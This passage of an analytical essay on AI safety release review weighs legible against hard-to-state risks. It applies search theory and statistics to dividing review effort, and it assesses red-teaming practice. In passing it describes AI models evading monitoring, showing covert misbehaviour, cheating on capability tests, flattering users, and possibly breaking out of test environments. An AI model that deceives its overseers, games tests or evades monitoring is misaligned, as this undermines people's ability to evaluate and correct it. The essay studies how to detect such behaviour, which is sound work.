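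Those boards were also skipping criteria that the law told them to consider. If a law simply required AI companies to consider structural risks, reviewers might do the minimum, as OpenAI may have done when it gave harmful manipulation a single paragraph in its legal-compliance document. The EPA's experience suggests that legislators may also write the duties around harms that alarm the public. Reviewers would then have to deal with those harms first, however serious they thought the others were.

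Stanford's panel had no legal backing, but it could hold up a grant. It used this power gently. When one team proposed a sensor to measure stress at work, the panel asked how the researchers would stop repressive employers from using it for surveillance. It eventually accepted a promise that every paper from the project would explain the design's privacy features and why they matter. An advisory group that can't hold up a release would probably have to settle for even less.

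## Is it a mistake to deal with the easy-to-state harms first?

Reviewers deciding on a single release are probably right to start with the harms they can state and test. Wei Dai has a serious argument that this order can be a mistake for researchers who want to prevent a catastrophe, but it depends on company leaders waiting until the dangers they understand are fixed, and they don't always wait. Even if Dai is wrong, somebody has to deal with structural risks, and people disagree about whether reviewers should.

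### Dai's argument

Dai is concerned with existential risk, the danger that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Leaders hold back an AI system while problems they understand seem unsolved.
2. Solving those problems therefore brings the release forward.
3. Problems that leaders don't understand won't stop them, and an earlier release leaves less time to solve those problems.
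4. Work on legible problems therefore does little to prevent an existential catastrophe, and may even make one more likely.
5. Making an illegible problem legible is worth more, because leaders will then wait for a solution to that problem too.

Dai compares work on legible problems to work that makes AI more capable, because both bring powerful AI closer. For obscure problems, Dai writes that making the problem highly legible is "almost as good as solving it". Solving it directly is not Dai's first choice, because a company is unlikely to use the solution while its leaders see no need for it.

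Dai's post gave no examples of illegible problems, because most readers would not understand them or would dismiss them as unreal. Many readers asked for some, and five days later Dai published a list of about 25. Some are philosophical, such as what moral claims mean and how to make AI good at philosophy. Others come from human nature. For instance, AI could give somebody enormous power that corrupts their values, or manipulate people without anyone intending it. One is plainly a structural risk: advanced AI may make coordination so easy that large organisations gain even more from their size, and power ends up in very few hands.

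A problem can also be legible to some people but not to others. A commenter on Dai's first post suggested gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence, as an illegible problem. Another replied that some people find it obvious, while others think it will disappear once AI systems do what their developers want.

### Do leaders wait?

Several commenters doubted the first step. One expected that competition would push companies to release a system even after someone had clearly shown that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

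OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability until it had stronger safeguards, which is close to what Dai predicts. But OpenAI had earlier released GPT-5.6 Sol despite finding more serious misbehaviour in it than in the previous model.

OpenAI's willingness to wait also depends on its competitors. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm the release, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The conditions make the rule stricter than this report suggests, but a danger that everyone at OpenAI understands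 may still delay a model for less time if competitors don't wait.

Dai responds to such doubts by replacing "legible problems" with "problems that are actually likely to hold up a release". The argument then works for those problems, but it covers much less. To use it against work on biological weapons, a critic would have to show both that the harm is easy to state and that the company would have delayed the release without that work.

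A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose a fix prevents a harm that would otherwise add *p* to the chance of catastrophe. Without the fix, there is a probability *q* that leaders release the system anyway. If they don't, they wait *d* months until somebody else finds a fix, and in each of those months researchers reduce the danger from other problems by *r*. On average, the fix lowers the chance of catastrophe by:

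*q* × *p* − (1 − *q*) × *d* × *r*

If leaders always wait, *q* is zero. The company would never have released the system with the fault, so the fix prevents nothing and its only effect is to lose months of delay. This is the case Dai has in mind. Now suppose *p* is 2 percentage points, *d* is three months and *r* is 0.1 points a month. The fix is then worth making if there is more than about a 13% chance that leaders would have gone ahead without it. If each month of delay were worth a full point, that figure would rise to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show how people who agree on the logic can reach different conclusions if they have different views of company leaders, or of how much researchers can do with extra time.

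The second step fails for legible problems that would not delay AI if left unsolved. Dai traced the argument to unease on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter replied that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down even if its written rules for how its models should behave were poor. If Carlsmith stayed away, the commenter argued, the rules would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

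The last step is also weaker if leaders release systems despite dangers they understand, because explaining another danger to them will then achieve less. One critic of Dai's list argued that a leader who slows down will face pressure from investors, lose their job or fall behind competitors. Explaining a danger could still help if the explanation reaches governments and voters, who can press all the companies at once.

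The argument applies even less directly to reviewers. Unlike researchers who remove a reason to wait by solving a problem, reviewers give leaders a reason to wait when they find one. Testing speeds up a release mainly when the model passes. Another commenter made a similar point about research on attacks, saying that if people keep breaking a model's safeguards, their results support more cautious policies.

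Even so, one reader wrote that the post had made them care slightly less about protecting against AI-related biological, chemical and nuclear threats. A review committee should be slow to draw the same lesson, because doing less of this work would be safe only if the company would hold the model back until somebody else had done it.

### Easier problems as preparation

Work on a legible problem may also teach people how to solve a less legible one. In a footnote, Dai attributes this argument to Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

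Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, writes that he expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble, because people can't always judge the consequences of what a model does, and a model might behave well until it is too late to stop it. He wanted to build the simple version anyway, because most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, and so had little interest in what might go wrong with it later. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, would also need a model to learn from such judgements.

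His experience suggests that solving an easy problem can make a harder one easier to understand. Once someone had built a working version of the method, people could examine faults they had previously been able to dismiss.

People disagree about how much this approach sped up AI development. One critic replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought that ChatGPT's conversational form and ease of use mattered more, and that another training method would have had a very similar effect. His "wild" guess was that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The disagreement probably can't be settled, because nobody can observe what the other companies would have done without ChatGPT.

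Dai questions how much the harder problems depend on the easier ones, and would ask Christiano whether some even less legible problem is safer and more valuable to work on. How much they depend probably varies across the problems on Dai's list. Experience with RLHF should help people understand how a model might learn to manipulate its users, because the method rewards answers that people like, but it will help very little in understanding what moral claims mean. Similarly, reviewers who learn from biology tests how to get a model to show its full ability should find this useful in testing for other kinds of misuse, but it won't help them much in studying how hospital staff come to depend on AI.

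Dai also suggests that people should move on once a problem becomes legible, because solving it may then do more harm than good. One commenter pointed out that this assumes a fairly sharp line between legible and illegible problems. If people come to understand a problem gradually, trying to solve it while they only half understand it may be a good way to clarify it.

### Fixes that make hidden problems worse

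In a comment on Dai's post, the researcher John Wentworth was more concerned that the ways people make progress on legible problems "often make the illegible problems actively worse", and he gave RLHF as his main example. He was also suspicious of Dai's argument about timing, because following it would mean avoiding a good change in case others respond badly.

Christiano describes one way it could be a mistake. Training on human ratings can stop a model from doing things that look bad, but some bad things look fine, so the faults that remain are the ones raters tend to miss. GPT-4o's sycophancy may have been a mild case of this. METR had a related worry that a later model might behave better only because it had learned to evade monitoring.

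Christiano replies that developers can still train some models without RLHF, or with weak raters whose judgements stronger raters check, and study the problems in those models. He adds that if companies couldn't use RLHF, they would try many cruder fixes before looking for a deeper one.

OpenAI already does something like what he describes in his first reply. It tests for dangerous abilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. This works less well for hidden intentions, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may do so even without training to refuse dangerous requests.

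Wentworth's worry would matter even if no fix ever changed a release date, but it doesn't mean companies should leave visible faults unfixed. Reviewers can ask how the developer achieved an improvement. If the developer trained the model on the same kind of test that reviewers use, a better score is weaker evidence than an equal improvement on a test not used in training.

### Are some problems obscure because they don't matter?

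One of Dai's critics suspected that many of the neglected problems "will have been neglected for good reason". A review committee can't spend a day on every worry that nobody can explain, and it may struggle to tell a deep problem from a confused one.

A critic of Dai's list suggested recording how much time people have spent trying to describe how each problem could lead to a catastrophe. The longer they had tried and failed, the more likely the problem could safely remain unsolved. This is a sensible test for problems that have had plenty of attention, but many on the list have had very little. The test could also mislead people about a danger that adds to many others but wouldn't cause a catastrophe by itself.

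Another objection is that most of the philosophical problems can wait until after people have built very powerful AI, as long as they can still correct it. Dai answered that human morality is unreliable and sometimes frightening, so the people making the corrections might make things worse. The objection is even weaker against the slow transfer of decisions to machines, because people would be losing their ability to correct the system.

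Dai's critics also asked for an AI problem that once seemed obscure and is now obviously important. Deceptive models are a fairly good candidate. In 2023 Christiano considered it a completely open question how likely such models were to emerge despite simple countermeasures. By 2026, researchers could measure covert misbehaviour, as in the o3 experiment that Apollo Research described. Such measurements don't show that a model has a long-term plan to deceive people, but they let reviewers study what was once a speculative worry. We can't infer from one case how many of Dai's 25 problems will turn out to matter.

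Problems can be obscure for reasons that have little to do with their importance. A commenter suggested that a problem may be obscure because it affects only future systems, requires difficult reasoning, conflicts with a mistaken assumption, or is politically or emotionally inconvenient. Knowing which reason applies can help reviewers decide what to do next, such as waiting for the next model or asking someone who has less at stake personally.

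### The case for measurable criteria

People who weren't involved in a decision can check it if it depends on a measurement. OpenAI sets its thresholds in advance and documents its advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, and can report suspected violations of the policy. An employee could therefore point out that a model had exceeded a threshold and the company had launched it without the required safeguards. It would be much harder to prove that the company had failed to think seriously enough about society's dependence on AI.

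Clear criteria also prevent vague objections from blocking every release. Any new model might weaken human institutions in some way that nobody can yet describe. If that possibility were enough to stop one release, it would stop them all, and the committee would soon either halt the company's work or ignore the objection. Managers could also use such an objection to delay a launch they disliked for other reasons.

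Dai has written that humanity "clearly shouldn't be attempting an AI transition now", and so would probably welcome a general halt. But a committee that advises on one company's launches is poorly placed to make that decision, because it can't stop competitors and its members have no public mandate to decide for everyone else.

Repeating the same test also shows whether models are getting safer or more dangerous. OpenAI says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needs automated tests that can keep up.

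Researchers can run repeated tests on complex tasks as well as simple ones. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes plans to regularly evaluate AI on long, messy tasks, including open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents had written. The verdict depends on the experts' judgement, but researchers can repeat the exercise with later models and see whether it changes. Much of the case for measurement is therefore a case for a consistent method, which safety reviewers could apply to harder subjects too.

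Measurable criteria have a less obvious drawback. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as though it had, "out of an abundance of caution", and strengthened its safeguards. Doubt about a risk without a threshold doesn't trigger this precaution, so it is more likely to leave the launch plan unchanged. Good criteria are a reason to take a bad test result seriously, but not to assume that an untested risk is small.

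### Who should deal with structural risks?

Some people would leave structural risks to institutions outside release review. OpenAI gave roughly this reason when it removed persuasion from its safety framework.

OpenAI (2026) makes a similar division in its public policy agenda. It puts the safety and security of its most advanced models and the protection of young users under "Safety", and workforce changes, AI literacy and deepfakes under "AI resilience in a changing world".

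There is a good argument for this division. If OpenAI held back a model because hospitals were becoming too dependent on AI, the hospitals could buy another company's model or keep using last year's. A health regulator could require all hospitals to keep enough staff who can work without AI, whichever model they use. The regulator could also change the rule as evidence accumulated, whereas a release committee has to decide before most of the evidence exists. It would also be strange for a company to decide alone how far doctors, teachers and judges should rely on its products.

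Kapoor and colleagues give a broader reason to look beyond release review. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, and think that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than how fast the technology improves. They therefore favour many kinds of defence, not only making models behave as intended. They consider resilience, roughly a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences and say it "must become central".

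But if resilience is so neglected, the institutions meant to provide it may not be ready. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that existing institutions need serious reform, and they are founding a non-profit, STABL, partly to study how to improve them. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to protect against the risks.

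Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, are more pessimistic. They argue that harmful uses of a new technology are easier to find than constructive ones, and that society can no longer consistently absorb the resulting shocks. Their examples include social media and industrially produced junk food. The claim that earlier societies coped better is hard to establish, since factories and cars also did great damage before laws addressed it. But even if institutions adapt as fast as they ever did, they may be too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

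The strongest objection to leaving structural risks to others is that nobody may take responsibility for them. A release committee can say that dependence on AI is a matter for society. The health regulator can say that it oversees hospitals and knows little about AI models, and each hospital can say that it bought an approved product and that its own use is too small to matter. All of them can be right while people lose the ability to take decisions back. There was a similar gap in responsibility for the "generic" safety problems of American nuclear plants.

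The developer can't solve this problem alone, but it may have information that nobody else has. A hospital knows how it uses a model, but the developer may be able to see that hundreds of hospitals have started using the same model for the same decision. If reviewers hand the risk to a regulator without that information, the regulator may not learn of the problem until the hospitals have lost the staff who could do the work.

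## How should a fixed amount of review effort be divided?

Reviewers remove the most expected harm in a fixed number of days if the last hour they spend on each risk removes about the same amount. Depending on the numbers, the best division may give a hard-to-state risk nearly all of the days, a few of them or none. Nobody has reliable numbers for most AI risks, but an invented example can still show which facts matter most and where common shortcuts go wrong.

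### Looking for a submarine

The mathematics comes from the US Navy. In 1946 the mathematician Bernard Koopman wrote up studies on how to search for an object at sea, such as an enemy submarine or a downed pilot. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, explains the simplest case. The object is in one of two areas, the searchers know how likely it is to be in each, and their ship can travel only a certain distance. They have to decide how much of that distance to cover in each area.

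Koopman assumed that the ship wanders at random within an area. It crosses its own track more and more often, so each extra mile covers less new water, and the chance of finding the object approaches certainty but never reaches it. Engler calls this assumption conservative but realistic, because navigational errors make even a systematic search somewhat random. Koopman's original report was confidential, but he published similar material openly in *The Theory of Search* (1957). Rescue services also came to use the theory, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains it for them in simplified form.

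In AI review, days can take the place of miles. For each risk, let *L* be the expected loss if nobody reviews it, meaning the probability of the harm multiplied by the damage. Let *a* be how easy the harm is to detect, and *x* the number of days that reviewers spend on it. The loss they avert is:

*L* × (1 − e^(−*ax*))

Five days of work avert 63% of the loss if *a* is 0.2, but less than 10% if *a* is 0.02. Reviewers want to avert as much loss as possible across all risks in the days they have.

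Further work on a risk averts loss at a rate of *L* × *a* × e^(−*ax*) per day, which is called its marginal return. Reviewers gain by moving an hour from a risk with a lower marginal return to one with a higher return. The higher return then falls a little and the lower one rises. Reviewers can gain nothing more once every risk they are working on has the same marginal return. A risk gets no time if even the first hour on it would avert less than the last hour spent elsewhere. Engler derives the same kind of threshold for areas of the sea.

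### Ten days and two risks

Suppose reviewers have ten days to divide between two risks. The numbers are invented. The legible risk has an expected loss of 10 units and is easy to detect (*a* = 0.2). The illegible risk has an expected loss of 100 units but is ten times harder to detect (*a* = 0.02).

At the start, work on either risk averts 2 units a day, because 10 × 0.2 and 100 × 0.02 both equal 2. But the return on the legible harm falls ten times as fast with each day of work. Reviewers should therefore spend ten times as long on the illegible risk to keep the two returns equal. Over ten days, that means about 0.9 days on the legible harm and 9.1 on the illegible risk, which averts 18.3 units. An even split averts 15.8 units, and spending all ten days on the legible harm averts 8.6.

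Now suppose the illegible risk is four times harder to detect, with *a* = 0.005. It is still ten times as severe as the legible harm, but the first day spent on it now averts only about half a unit. The best split becomes about 7.0 days on the legible harm and 3.0 on the illegible risk. How to divide the time therefore depends on how hard each harm is to detect as well as how severe it is.

| Days on legible harm / illegible risk | Units averted if *a* = 0.02 for the illegible risk | Units averted if *a* = 0.005 |
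|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 7.0 / 3.0 | 13.3 | 9.0 |
| 5 / 5 | 15.8 | 8.8 |
| 0.9 / 9.1 | 18.3 | 6.1 |
| 0 / 10 | 18.1 | 4.9 |

The best split also depends on the total number of days. In the harder case, the return on the legible harm falls far enough to make the illegible risk worth starting after 6.9 days. Reviewers with only three days, as the UK AI Security Institute had for Claude Opus 4.6, should spend all of them on the legible harm. With 20 days, they should spend about 7 on the legible harm and 13 on the illegible risk. It can therefore be sensible to neglect hard-to-state risks in a very short review, and almost all the benefit of a longer review may come from covering them.

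### What the model assumes

The example treats the expected losses as known. Other industries can sometimes come close to knowing them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite a US aviation standard under which failures that prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They write that AI companies mostly use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk, and so have no direct estimate of likelihood or severity. For a risk such as the slow transfer of decisions to machines, someone could defend almost any value of *L*. A person keen to have that risk reviewed could multiply *L* by ten and claim most of the reviewers' time.

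Ziosi and colleagues mention methods that planners use to make decisions of this kind about climate and disaster risks. Planners test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. These methods are largely untested for advanced AI, but the table allows a small version of such a test. If reviewers don't know which value of *a* is right, an even split is at most about 2.5 units worse than the best choice. The 7.0/3.0 split could be about 5 units worse, and the 0.9/9.1 split about 3. An even split is crude, but it limits the loss if reviewers misjudge how testable a risk is.

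The formula also assumes that finding a problem leads to a remedy. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming for generative AI, found that this work often starts late. Eleven participants described red-teaming that began after the software had been built, and four said it started just before release, when fixes can be expensive. Suppose only a quarter of what reviewers learn about the illegible risk leads to a fix, while everything they learn about the legible harm does. The illegible risk then counts as 25 units instead of 100. Even with *a* at 0.02, its share of the ten days falls from 9.1 to 2.8.

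That result supports leaving structural risks to others, since a release committee can do little about them. But the value of a finding depends on who receives it, so the same three days of work would be worth more if the company sent the results to a health regulator that could act on them.

The example also treats the two risks as independent, so that reviewers learn nothing about one by working on the other. In AI review, work on one risk often does reveal something about another. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, for example, also revealed how the model cheats. The formula should give work on one risk some credit for what reviewers learn about the other, but it doesn't.

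Finally, the formula assumes that the first hour spent on any risk is the most productive. de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought this fairly realistic for many military searches but a poor fit for some other kinds, and derived a more general rule. Engler gives mine prospecting and oil exploration as examples of a poor fit. A vague AI risk may be another, because reviewers may spend the first days building scenarios and find nothing until those work. If the illegible risk needed four days of preparation, reviewers who spent only three days on it would find nothing. They would have to give it substantially more time or leave it for another release.

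### Is it worth learning whether a risk can be tested?

According to Engler, Koopman showed that searchers gain nothing by changing their plan halfway if all they have learned is that the object hasn't turned up yet. But reviewers can also find out that a risk is easier to test than they thought, or make it easier to test.

*Search with Improvements of Detection Rates* (1987) examines a searcher, such as someone looking for a ball lost in a field, who can spend effort on improving the chance of detection as well as on looking. In the harder version of the AI example, suppose that two days spent on a better test would raise *a* from 0.005 to 0.02. Reviewers could then avert 14.9 units in the remaining eight days, compared with 9.0 if they used the poor test for all ten.

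Reviewers will seldom know beforehand that a better test is possible. Suppose there is an even chance that the illegible risk is testable, with *a* = 0.02, and an even chance that no test will reveal anything. Reviewers who don't know which is true do best to spend 4.1 days on the legible harm and 5.9 on the illegible risk. This averts 11.2 units on average, although half the time the 5.9 days are wasted.

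Now suppose the reviewers can find out in a day, perhaps by asking several hospitals whether they keep records of how often doctors overrule the model. If the records exist, the reviewers can avert 16.6 units in the remaining nine days. If not, they spend those days on the legible harm and avert 8.3. The average is 12.5, so using a day to find out gains 1.3 units, even though the reviewers find no harm that day. This gain is the value of information, which is how much better people can expect to do if they learn something before deciding.

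If the enquiry took two days, the average would be 11.4 units, still slightly better than not asking. At three days it would be 10.3, and reviewers would do better to guess. But a three-day enquiry could still be worthwhile over several releases. Reviewers who already know the answer avert 13.5 units on average in a ten-day review, 2.3 more than those who don't. The enquiry would reduce the harm averted in the first review by about 0.8 units, and the next review would more than make up for that as long as the answer still applies to the new model.

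Health researchers have made the same calculation for medical studies. Fenwick, Steuten, Knies and colleagues (2020), in *Value of information analysis for research decisions*, note that when a health service has a fixed budget, a bad choice leaves patients in worse health, so people can estimate the value of evidence that improves the choice. But research funders don't routinely use such methods, according to *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization?*, a commentary on the same project, and AI companies probably won't either. A rough estimate would often be enough, since the main question is whether any answer would change the plan.

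Reviewers can also use that question to rule out work. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises specifying which decisions depend on an AI evaluation before starting to build it. The day spent investigating hospital records would be worth nothing to this review if no finding would change the company's decision to release the model or the reviewers' schedule.

### How much is left to find?

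Reviewers can also use their findings so far to estimate how much new material another day of review is likely to bring. Suppose a red team has made 40 findings and sorted them into types, such as leaking a password or deleting the wrong file, and 10 of those types have come up only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new type is 10 divided by 40, or 25%.

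If the team shuffled its 40 findings, the last one would be new compared with the other 39 only if its type appeared once in the whole set. Ten of the 40 findings meet that condition, so the chance is 10 in 40. The next finding should be new about as often, or slightly less often because the team will compare it with 40 findings rather than 39.

The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have missed. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Böhme treated each kind of behaviour as a species and tested the approach on six open-source programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The estimates were reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on earlier results. The reliability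 of such estimators is still an open question, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes further checks on them.

The estimate is rough with 40 findings. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error at about 0.61 divided by the number of findings, which implies a typical error of up to about 12 percentage points here. The formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guaranteed margin of error, at 95% confidence, of 83 points for 40 findings, which is too wide to be useful, and about 8 points for 4,000.

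Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using the same fraction to decide when to release software. The fraction is an upper bound only on average, although they call it a conservative one. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 50 reports averaged 8.1%, while the true figure averaged 7.7%. The estimate was below the true figure in 43% of trials, so a company that relied on a single estimate would often underestimate its risk.

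They also stress that what the estimate means depends on who makes the findings. If the reports come from ordinary users, 25% is the chance that the next report reveals a new type of problem for users. If they come from a red team, it applies only to that team's next finding, and users may behave very differently. The figure doesn't measure how serious a new type would be. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts its findings. A team that counts each deleted file as a separate type will have more types seen once, and so a higher estimate, than one that puts them all under "careless deletion".

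The most important limit of the Good–Turing estimate is that it covers only harms the review method can reveal. A red team could prompt a chatbot until almost every finding repeated an earlier one. The estimate would then be close to zero, but the team would have learned nothing about whether hospital staff can still work without the chatbot.

### Ranking risks by score

Most committees will probably score each risk and start with the highest-scoring ones, rather than fit exponential curves to them. A common tool for this is a risk matrix, a table of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a rating such as "medium" or "high".

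Cox (2008) analysed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller risk. Suppose a matrix counts any likelihood below 10% as low and any loss above 100 units as high. It rates a high loss as "medium" if the likelihood is low and "high" if the likelihood is medium. A 9% chance of losing 1,000 units then gets "medium", although the expected loss is 90 units, while a 12% chance of losing 110 units gets "high", with an expected loss of about 13 units.

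Cox found that risk matrices can lead to worse decisions than chance when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. AI risks may well follow that pattern. Models often get minor facts wrong, while help with a working biological weapon would be very rare and far more serious. The ratings are also subjective, and Cox notes that two people may give the same risks opposite ratings.

More precise scores would fix some of this, but they wouldn't answer Cox's further objection that organisations can't allocate resources well from the ratings alone. A matrix doesn't show how much a day of work would achieve. In the ten-day example, lowering *a* from 0.02 to 0.005 doesn't change the illegible risk's likelihood or severity, so the risk would stay in the same cell, but the best number of days to spend on it falls from 9.1 to 3.0.

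Some scoring systems favour legible harms by counting ease of detection towards the score. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red-teaming system from Microsoft Research that scores each failure out of 5. In the paper's experiments, severity counted for 35% of the score, the extent of the damage for 25%, and reproducibility and the judge's confidence for 20% each. A moderate failure, with 3 out of 5 for severity and extent, scores 3.8 if it happens every time and the judge is certain of it. A failure of the worst severity and extent scores 3.4 if it is hard to reproduce and the judge is only 20% confident. Reviewers who worked down the list from the highest score would deal with the moderate failure first.

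Reviewers have good reason to consider how confident they are in a finding, since one that nobody can reproduce may be a mistake. But low confidence may also be a reason to look again. A committee could judge severity and confidence separately, sending well-established failures to engineers for repair and severe but doubtful ones to other reviewers for more study.

The same system also uses its results to decide where to search next. In one run of 99 tests, it tried each of 12 risk categories once without finding a failure, then found its first on test 13. Of the 87 tests after the initial scan, 58 went to the two weakest categories. This makes some sense, and in the main experiments the approach found more failures than a fixed list of prompts for every model where the two could be compared. But the system chooses categories mainly by how often the model has failed in them and ignores how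 bad the failures were, so it can spend time on frequent small failures at the expense of rare large ones.

### Reserving time for open-ended work

A committee could instead set aside a fixed share of its days for risks without an established test. It could spend them on open-ended red-teaming, which looks for new kinds of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from red-teaming by experts in a particular field.

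The best argument for reserving a share of effort for illegible risks is that the last days spent on a well-tested harm achieve little. In the ten-day example, the first day on the legible harm averts 1.8 units and the tenth averts 0.3. The first day on the illegible risk averts 0.5 units even in the harder case, so moving the tenth day to it is worthwhile. If the illegible risk were completely untestable, the company would lose only 0.3 units. Reserving three days would lose 1.1 units if they produced nothing, and would gain 4.7 if *a* were 0.02.

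These figures depend on the legible harm being easy to test thoroughly. If its *a* were also 0.02, reviewers would still be making good progress on the tenth day, so setting time aside as a reserve would lose more of that progress. A company should therefore find out what the last few days of its biology or cybersecurity tests usually add before it decides how much time to move.

It is hard to know how much effort to reserve for open-ended study, and reviewers can't adjust a fixed share in response to what they find. If a model were breaking out of its test environment, it would make little sense to continue a study of writing habits. Reviewers may also fill the reserved days with work that looks exploratory but is sure to produce a documented result. Zhang and colleagues' system reserves some of its tests too, aiming to base every fourth one on a case from an existing collection, whatever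 the earlier results. This helps the search keep covering known dangers but does less to find unfamiliar ones.

Checking where findings are concentrated helps reviewers divide their effort. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes another automated red-teaming system, uses the Gini–Simpson index to detect whether a few easily triggered weaknesses are dominating the search. To calculate the index, square each type's share of the findings, add the squares, and subtract the total from 1. If 36 of 40 findings are of one type and the other four are all different, the index is 0.19. If the findings are spread evenly over five types, it is 0.80. A low index would be a reason to redirect some time, but risks that have produced no findings don't affect it.

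### Stopping when returns fall

Reviewers could also work on each risk until new results become scarce, then move on. Of the three rules, this comes closest to equal marginal returns because it responds to what a day of work produces. It can also save a lot of effort. Böhme describes how Google's fuzzing service gave more than 50 software projects roughly equal time, although some fuzzing campaigns stopped making progress after a few hours and others kept making it for days.

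AI companies have similar opportunities. OpenAI, for example, could replace the two biology tests it suspects are now too easy, or use that time elsewhere, and still give biology as much attention as the danger deserves.

The rule works badly at the start of an unfamiliar investigation. In Zhang and colleagues' run, the first failure came on the 13th test, so a reviewer who stopped after 12 would have missed it. Open-ended work therefore needs a minimum period in which a lack of results doesn't count against it, and a company would have to set that period before the work begins.

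Reviewers can also mistake a stable result for a complete search. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the average failure rate rose only from 57.7% to 57.8% between 225 and 285 tests. But the rate ranged from 27.7% to 77.0% depending on which AI model judged the answers and steered the search. More tests with the same judge would have made each figure steadier without explaining the difference.

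Finding no failures is not always a reason to stop testing, either. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1 in 174. A model that gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts would pass such a test 95% of the time. Reviewers would need about 30,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%.

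How long testing should continue also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5% of the time, 915 prompts without a harmful answer are enough to justify release. If both rates are 100 times lower, the regulator needs about 92,000. A rule that ends every test after the same number of harmless answers would therefore stop too early for the rarest and worst harms.

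A better test is often worth more than a longer one. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would produce harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable model 10% of the time. If one such campaign produces no harm, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. But reviewers can know those percentages only if they have tried the campaign on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. To check a test for the slow transfer of decisions to machines, they would need to try it on hospitals or ministries that had clearly lost control of their decisions and on others that had clearly kept it.

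## Which review practices bring hard-to-state risks in?

A committee that sets aside days for unfamiliar risks still needs a way to find them. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to weigh qualitative warnings, but that helps only if someone has a warning to give. Five practices might produce such warnings: open-ended red-teaming by people from varied settings, structured hazard analysis, periodic assessment of a whole company, safety cases, and independent audits. Structured hazard analysis probably suits structural risks best, because analysts study the people and institutions around a model as well as the model. There is little evidence for it, though, and nobody appears to have tried any two of these practices on the same AI system and compared the results.

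### Red-teaming by people from varied settings

Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that companies still need human red-teamers, even though automated attackers find more weaknesses on standard safety benchmarks, and do so faster and more cheaply. A benchmark covers only the harms, attacks and settings that its makers chose in advance. An automated attacker can search these thoroughly, but it won't reveal what the makers left out.

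Gaikwad gives examples from two older fields. For about 20 years, academic cryptographers judged a system by its mathematics. Ross Anderson's 1993 survey of fraud against bank cash machines found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, setup mistakes, and criminals exploiting the bank's own procedures. The other example is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen. Manufacturers had calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020, researchers reported that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device showed as normal. Others had documented the problem by 2005 without prompting a fix, so finding a gap in a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will close it.

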